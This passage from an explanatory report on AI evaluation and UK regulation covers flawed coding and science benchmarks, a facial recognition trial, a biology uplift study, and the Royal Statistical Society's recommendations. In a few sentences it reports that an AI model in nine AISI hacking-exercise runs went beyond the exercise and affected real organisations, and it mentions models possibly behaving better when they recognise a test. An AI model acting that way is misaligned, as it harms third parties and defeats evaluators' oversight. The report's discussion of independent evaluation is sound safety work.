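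OpenAI chose problems that a model had struggled with, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, and 362 were not audited. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If the 82 were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The usual formula gives that score an interval of roughly 77% to 84%, but nobody could have told from the interval that a sixth of the problems were faulty.

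The second reason is the contamination that Goodson described in 2023. Every model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can tell from the score how far the effects cancel out.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. OpenAI sells coding models, so it is not a neutral judge of coding benchmarks, but it published worked examples that others can check, and some of them implicate its own models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail,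 including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems.

Science benchmarks have similar problems. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard questions for experts. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 of its physics questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. The 95% interval for the error rate among text-only physics questions of that kind is about 10% to 25%.

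The evidence also supports the Society's complaint that results are hard to compare. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its test set-up in February 2026. Marie noted that developers' published coding scores in one week of September put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 far behind. He blamed the confusion on developers giving very little detail about how they obtained their scores.

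### Right once or right every time

A single score can also hide inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants.

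Some of that fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The consistency figure is still more useful for a hospital or a bank that wants to leave a task unattended.

Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five calibration models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and kept only those where failure would look absurd, so 85.8% is not a measure of how reliable these models are on easy tasks in general. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm buying software to summarise letters would learn little from the overall score. But their reporting is much closer to what the Society wants. They gave 95% intervals for the main comparison and published only about a fifth of the questions, which should slow contamination.

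### Facial recognition on real streets

The Society's public-sector example is live facial recognition, in which police cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The Society says that claims about performance sometimes lack details of sampling, confidence intervals or results for different groups, but it names no police force or product. Police bodies commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which came out the same month and includes nearly all of these details.

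The test used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. The crowds included 401 volunteers, who each walked past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory used Corsight's software to compare faces in the video with about 180,000 custody photographs. It counted how often the software recognised the volunteers when their own photographs were on the list. When those photographs were left out, any match was a false alert. Police can set a higher match threshold to reduce false alerts, but the software then misses more of the people they are looking for.

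| Match threshold | Listed people recognised | False alerts in about 4,000 walks | False alert rate, everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0% |

At a threshold of 55, which some deployments have used, the standard error of the recognition rate is 0.9 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 87.5% to 91.1%. The false alert rate is much less certain. Only three people set off the seven alerts, and the group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them. For a more realistic watchlist of 18,000 faces, the laboratory divides the rate by ten, which gives one false alert per 5,700 people. It gives no interval for that headline figure, but the standard error is consistent with a rate as high as roughly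 1 in 2,400. At those two rates, the estimated 38,000 people who passed the cameras on Oxford Street on 16 July 2022 would set off about 7 or about 16 false alerts.

The National Physical Laboratory considers the software equitable at threshold 55 because it found no statistically significant difference between groups. This offers limited reassurance because the test included only 60 Black women, and under the laboratory's rule a study with fewer would have been more likely to find the software equitable. Police guidance suggests that false alerts should stay below 1 in 1,000. At threshold 50, with 18,000 faces on the list, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, and the laboratory judges the software not equitable. At 55 the rate falls to about 1 in 1,200, but its standard error is as large as the rate itself, so the true rate could be above the suggested limit.

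The test used real crowds, which makes it more realistic than most, but it may still overstate the system's accuracy. The days were all sunny, the organisers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones, and the volunteers' reference photographs were taken the same day. A wanted person may avoid the camera, and the police photograph may be years old. The recognition rate ranged from 84% at one deployment to 93% at another, a slightly larger difference than that between ethnic and gender groups. More Black volunteers attended the deployment with the highest rate, which probably explains part of why they were recognised more often. The evaluation also did not cover the officer's decision about whether to act on an alert.

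### A drug-style trial of a safety claim

In 2023 the Society presented the randomised trial as the standard to follow. Governments worry that LLMs may help beginners do laboratory work that someone could misuse, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Leading models already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but benchmarks don't measure what a person can do in a laboratory.

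They randomly assigned 153 novices, 77 to use LLMs as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone, and followed them for eight weeks. They registered the main outcome in advance, and the assessors did not know which group a participant belonged to. The main analysis kept the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions and counted them as not finishing, so that uneven drop-out could not make either group's results look better.

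Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant difference, but it could not rule out that LLMs more than doubled the chance of success. A trial would need around 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The models date from mid-2025, so the result is a poor guide to those available in late 2026. Even so, readers can see how uncertain the trial's result is, which is rarely true of a benchmark score.

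### Plenty of guidance, all of it voluntary

Testers who want to report uncertainty now have published instructions. Miller's formulas appeared in 2024, and NIST's publication AI 800-3 applies statistical models to the results of 22 leading LLMs on three benchmarks. The models estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source, and they measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. AISI's hierarchical approach has similar aims.

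General testing practice is less settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST invited comments on a draft guide until 31 March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the guide is voluntary. AISI's international network excluded tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, from its July guidance (NAAIMES, 2026), but said many of the practices apply to them. In the report on its pilot evaluation, ARIA 0.1, NIST lists capturing measurement uncertainty among the things it is still developing.

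The best recent work, such as Google's intervals and OpenAI's audits, is clearly better than what Bean and colleagues usually found. But their count stops at 2024, before most of this guidance existed. Someone would have to repeat it on papers from 2025 and 2026 to find out whether ordinary practice has changed.

In Significance, a magazine the Society helps to publish, some members of its AI Task Force propose a new profession of AI evaluators. They call these evaluators "AI phronesticians", after Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, and liken them to pharmacists who dispense AI as a medicine. A phronestician would combine statistics, computer science, information governance and data ethics, and would remain responsible for a system after its launch. The proposal is the members' own view. They argue that sharing these duties among several existing jobs dilutes responsibility, but they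 offer no evidence that a new job title would prevent failures.

Their list of skills also omits knowledge of the subject being tested. Finding the faulty coding problems required software engineers, and finding the wrong answers required people who could follow the physics. A statistician could have correctly calculated the margin of error for either benchmark without noticing these faults.

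## Powers and skills for regulators: the July 2026 paper and what followed

Sector regulators know hospitals, schools or banks well, but many lack staff who can judge how a statistical model behaves. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics*, which the AI Task Force published on 8 July 2026, addresses this problem in three sectors and makes five recommendations.

### Patients, pupils and savers

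Researchers often receive patient records without names or other direct identifiers. The Society argues that removing these no longer settles whether someone could identify a patient, because that also depends on the model applied to the records and on what other data an attacker can link to them.

In an invented example, a hospital releases 100,000 patient records. Someone looking for a neighbour's record knows the neighbour's year of birth, which 1 patient in 80 shares, and district, which 1 in 50 shares. If the two are unrelated, about 100,000 ÷ (80 × 50) = 25 records match. One more fact that is true of 1 patient in 25 would leave about one record. An AI model might supply that fact by inferring an unrecorded illness from a pattern of prescriptions. The risk would then be much higher even though the hospital's data had not changed. The Society therefore wants tests against realistic attempts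 at re-identification, and reassessment as models improve.

The health case also covers reproducibility. Traditionally, researchers who apply the same methods to the same data should get the same results. In the Society's *A conversation with the RSS Head of Policy*, Everett says this assumes that other people can inspect, apply and repeat the method, and that AI can undermine all three assumptions. The Society concludes that exact repetition is no longer a realistic general standard, and that researchers should measure how stable their results are. For example, a team might run its analysis 200 times with different random starting points and report that a drug's estimated benefit stayed between 8% and 12% in 190 of them.

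The Society gives up on exact repetition rather quickly, even though other researchers can often rerun an open model if the original team archives the version and random settings it used. Stability also doesn't guarantee truth, because a model trained on biased records may give the same wrong answer 200 times.

In education, the Society is most concerned about AI tutors, which infer what a pupil knows from limited information and use that to choose the next lesson. Suppose a pupil gets three out of four fractions questions right. If the questions are equally hard, a 95% interval for the share of such questions she can answer runs from about 30% to 95%. If the tutor moves her on to algebra, she may understand fractions well or hardly at all, and later lessons will build on any misjudgement. Data from other pupils would narrow the range. The Society says, without citing a source, that current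 tutors do not typically show users how confident they are.

No regulator in England clearly has the job of checking whether AI tools used in teaching are reliable. Ofsted inspects schools and Ofqual oversees exams and qualifications, but neither has an explicit mandate to assess these tools. Individual teachers have to judge for themselves, usually without the information they need.

The finance case concerns "targeted support", a service between personal financial advice and general guidance in which a firm makes a recommendation to a group of customers with similar characteristics. In another invented example, a firm suggests that 1,000 people with large sums in their current accounts move the money into an investment fund. This suits 850 of them, but the other 150 will soon need the cash. The firm could advertise an 85% success rate even if most of the 150 had irregular incomes.

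The Financial Conduct Authority regulates the advice but pays less attention to the tools that produce it. The Society asks the regulator to stress in its guidance that firms should be open about how they form the groups and how much the right recommendation varies within them. It does not want the regulator to check every AI system that firms use.

All three cases are arguments about what could go wrong. The paper contains no re-identification rates, no error rates for tutors and no example of a saver who lost money, so a minister could not use it to decide which gap to close first.

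### Five recommendations

The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS launches report on role of statistics in AI regulation* assigns two of the recommendations to the government and the other three to regulators. The full paper also assigns the government some work under the second recommendation.

| Recommendation | Who would act |
|---|---|
| 1. Make someone responsible for finding and closing gaps in AI regulation | Government |
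| 2. Evaluate AI systems in the conditions in which people use them | Regulators, with government funding research on methods and publishing a guide for the public sector |
| 3. Let regulators require firms to produce evidence about high-risk systems | Government |
| 4. Build statistical skills within regulators | Regulators |
| 5. Give organisations statistical guidance on evaluating the AI they buy | Regulators |

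Under recommendation 1, either the science department or AISI would look for uses of AI that no regulator covers and decide who should regulate them. It would also check regularly whether each regulator has the statistical skills it needs. This role is much smaller than the statutory one the Task Force suggested for AISI in January 2025.

The Society says the gap exists partly because AISI is "focused on existential risk". That description is too narrow. AISI was set up to test new types of advanced AI, and it has also studied voters and workplace productivity. It tests AI models' hacking skills too, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the US developer Anthropic, describes such testing of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. A cyberattack on a business can do serious damage without threatening humanity's survival. The Society's practical point still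 holds, because little of AISI's work would help a school choose an AI maths tutor.

### Testing a replacement model

Recommendation 5 includes three minimum checks for organisations that use AI. They should be able to confirm that someone has evaluated the system in its actual setting, that the rules guiding its behaviour are open to audit, and that there is a defined way to test, before a new or updated model goes live, whether it matches the old one. The last check matters because suppliers update their models often.

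The Society does not say what "matches" means. Medical researchers have a suitable method, the non-inferiority trial, in which they decide in advance how large a loss they would tolerate. A new treatment passes only if the data rule out a larger loss.

Suppose an old model is right in 90% of 1,000 cases and its replacement in 89% of another 1,000, and the buyer will tolerate a loss of 3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

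SE = √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000 + 0.89 × 0.11 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.37 points

The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval for the loss is 1 + 1.645 × 1.37, or about 3.3 points. The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the usual 1.96 because the buyer only needs to limit the error in one direction. This is more than the buyer will accept, so the replacement fails. With 2,000 cases each and the same percentages, the upper end falls to about 2.6 points and the replacement passes.

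| Invented test | Observed loss | Upper bound on the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate cases each | 1 point | 3.3 points | Fail |
| 2,000 separate cases each | 1 point | 2.6 points | Pass |
| The same 1,000 cases for both | 1 point | 2.4 points | Pass |
| 100 separate cases each | 7 points | 14.9 points | Fail |

The third row shows the result if only the old model was right on 40 cases and only the new one was right on 30. Testing both models on the same cases needs fewer cases than doubling the sample, and here it works slightly better.

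The last row shows why a buyer shouldn't accept a supplier's statement that an update caused "no significant drop". If the old model gets 90 out of 100 right and the new one 83, the difference isn't statistically significant on an ordinary test, because 100 cases are too few. If buyers accept that result, suppliers benefit from testing as little as possible. Under a non-inferiority rule, suppliers benefit from testing more, though the rule will sometimes reject a good product. A replacement exactly as good as the old model would fail about 28% of the time if each model were tested on its own set of 1,000 cases, and about 6% of the time with 2,000.

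A new model can also pass overall while doing serious harm to a small group. If the old model was right for 810 of 900 adults and 90 of 100 children, and the new one is right for 820 adults and 70 children, overall accuracy still falls by one point, but accuracy for children falls by 20. Small losses can also add up. If each of five updates lowers accuracy by one point, the total loss is five points, so the buyer should keep comparing new versions with the original.

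### Evidence from the firm or from someone else

Recommendation 3 would let regulators make firms produce evidence that does not yet exist. A regulator could, for instance, require a firm to find out how its model responds when someone tries to re-identify patients. The Society points out that firms often have little incentive to look for evidence of harm.

That incentive would remain after the regulator ordered a test. A firm could choose easy cases or report the most flattering of several measures. The paper does not ask for independent testing, or for outsiders to have access to models. A regulator could do a lot to prevent this by setting the cases and the analysis in advance and repeating some of the tests itself, but it would need powers and staff for that too.

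Outsiders have reviewed Anthropic's safety claims using evidence that the company produced about itself. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. The three reviewers work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither.

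Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An outside reader can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and gives four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. If each line alone would halve the odds of such misalignment, four unrelated lines would cut them to a sixteenth, but four that shared a flaw might do little more than halve them. Such a flaw could arise if models behaved better whenever they recognised a test, a possibility that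 Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. A reader can notice this overlap without access to a model, but can't establish from the report whether the tests happened as described or what the company left out.

Evaluators with greater access face different restrictions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

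Even a pre-release evaluation may involve little independent testing. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. METR did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. METR has still been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

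Anthropic reports that in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI learned this by running the model itself, but it had deliberately given the model internet access, so the episode also shows that independent tests can do harm.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't yet audit this kind of risk properly, because methods aren't settled and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify. Software that reads scans is much easier to audit, because doctors can usually establish later whether a patient had the disease. A regulator with its own set of scans could therefore check a supplier's figures directly. The Society could have asked for more than a power to demand evidence, at least in medicine.

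### Who would do the work

New powers would achieve little without people to use them. In February 2026 regulators told a parliamentary committee that a lack of resources was their main difficulty, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The article counts at least 13 UK regulators with some responsibility for AI. The Society calls the need for statistical skills urgent but does not estimate how many specialists regulators should hire or what they would cost.

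Finding specialists may be harder than paying for them. If each of 13 regulators hired four specialists at £90,000 a year, including overheads, it would cost roughly £4.7 million a year. But the regulators would have to find 52 suitable people while competing with banks and AI developers that can pay more. The Society suggests that regulators could share a pool of experts, which looks like the most realistic option. Those experts would still need to work with people who know the sector, for the same reason that coding benchmarks need software engineers.

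Buyers would also have to spend time and money on testing. If an expert needs five minutes to mark each answer, marking 2,000 answers takes about 167 hours. A large hospital might manage that once a year, but a primary school could not do it every time a supplier updated an AI tutor. One shared test for all the schools using the product would be far more sensible than 20,000 separate ones, though someone would have to organise and pay for it.

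### After the change of government

Within two weeks of the paper's publication, a new Prime Minister had taken office and the science department named in recommendation 1 no longer existed. Kanishka Narayan became Minister for AI on 20 July, with the right to attend Cabinet. On 3 August Sarah Cumbers, the Royal Statistical Society's chief executive, sent Narayan a letter titled *AI policy and the role of statistics in evaluation and regulation* (2026).

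The letter repeats the recommendations on regulatory gaps, powers to require evidence, and statistical skills, but no longer specifies which part of government should look for the gaps. It also makes government responsible for building statistical skills, whereas the July summary gave that job to regulators. This is an improvement, since regulators who already complain of a lack of resources are unlikely to build a new speciality without help.

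In the letter, the Society also viewed the UK's system more favourably than before. In 2023 it doubted that existing regulators could cope and praised the EU's approach. In July 2026 it declined to choose between the EU's more centralised rules and the UK's reliance on sector regulators, though it said the UK model reflected "a sensible intuition". In the August letter it said its work supported "the broad logic" of the UK approach. Neither 2026 document mentions the earlier doubts. The more favourable tone may partly be tact, as the Society was introducing itself to a minister. It still said that the system's success depended on regulators being able to evaluate AI, and that many lacked the expertise.

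Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights saw similar gaps and wanted a bigger change. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, it says that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation and calls for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants that regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

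A single regulator would put scarce statisticians in one place and reduce arguments about responsibility. But it would have to learn how hospitals, schools and banks work, which existing regulators already know. The Society's plan could offer most of the same benefits at less cost, but only if the body looking for gaps could make regulators act on what it found. The committee has a better answer to the problem of the primary school. It says developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their products, and that whoever is best able to prevent harm should be responsible for it. The Society's guidance would help buyers ask better questions but still leave them much of the checking.

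The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, had published its recommendations four days earlier. They include a staged rollout of new tools, continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers for the medicines regulator, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). These recommendations fit the Society's view that one-off approval is weak oversight.

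The Commission's earlier call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% disagreed that current regulation was sufficient (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). People chose whether to respond, so the 73% is not an estimate of what doctors or the public think.

The Health Research Authority, one of the bodies the Society named in its health case, also wanted clearer boundaries. In its response, it said it had told the Commission that organisations need to know when work with AI counts as research and which rules then apply (HRA, 2026). It did not mention measuring re-identification risk or reproducibility.

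This agreement is not evidence that the Society influenced anyone. The committee launched its inquiry in July 2025 and the Commission's call for evidence closed in February 2026, both before either Task Force paper appeared. The uptake the Society has recorded is modest and concerns the March paper. According to Everett, the chair of the UK Statistics Authority mentioned that paper in a speech in early July. The government has promised to respond to the Commission. It had two months to answer the human rights committee but had not done so by 17 November.
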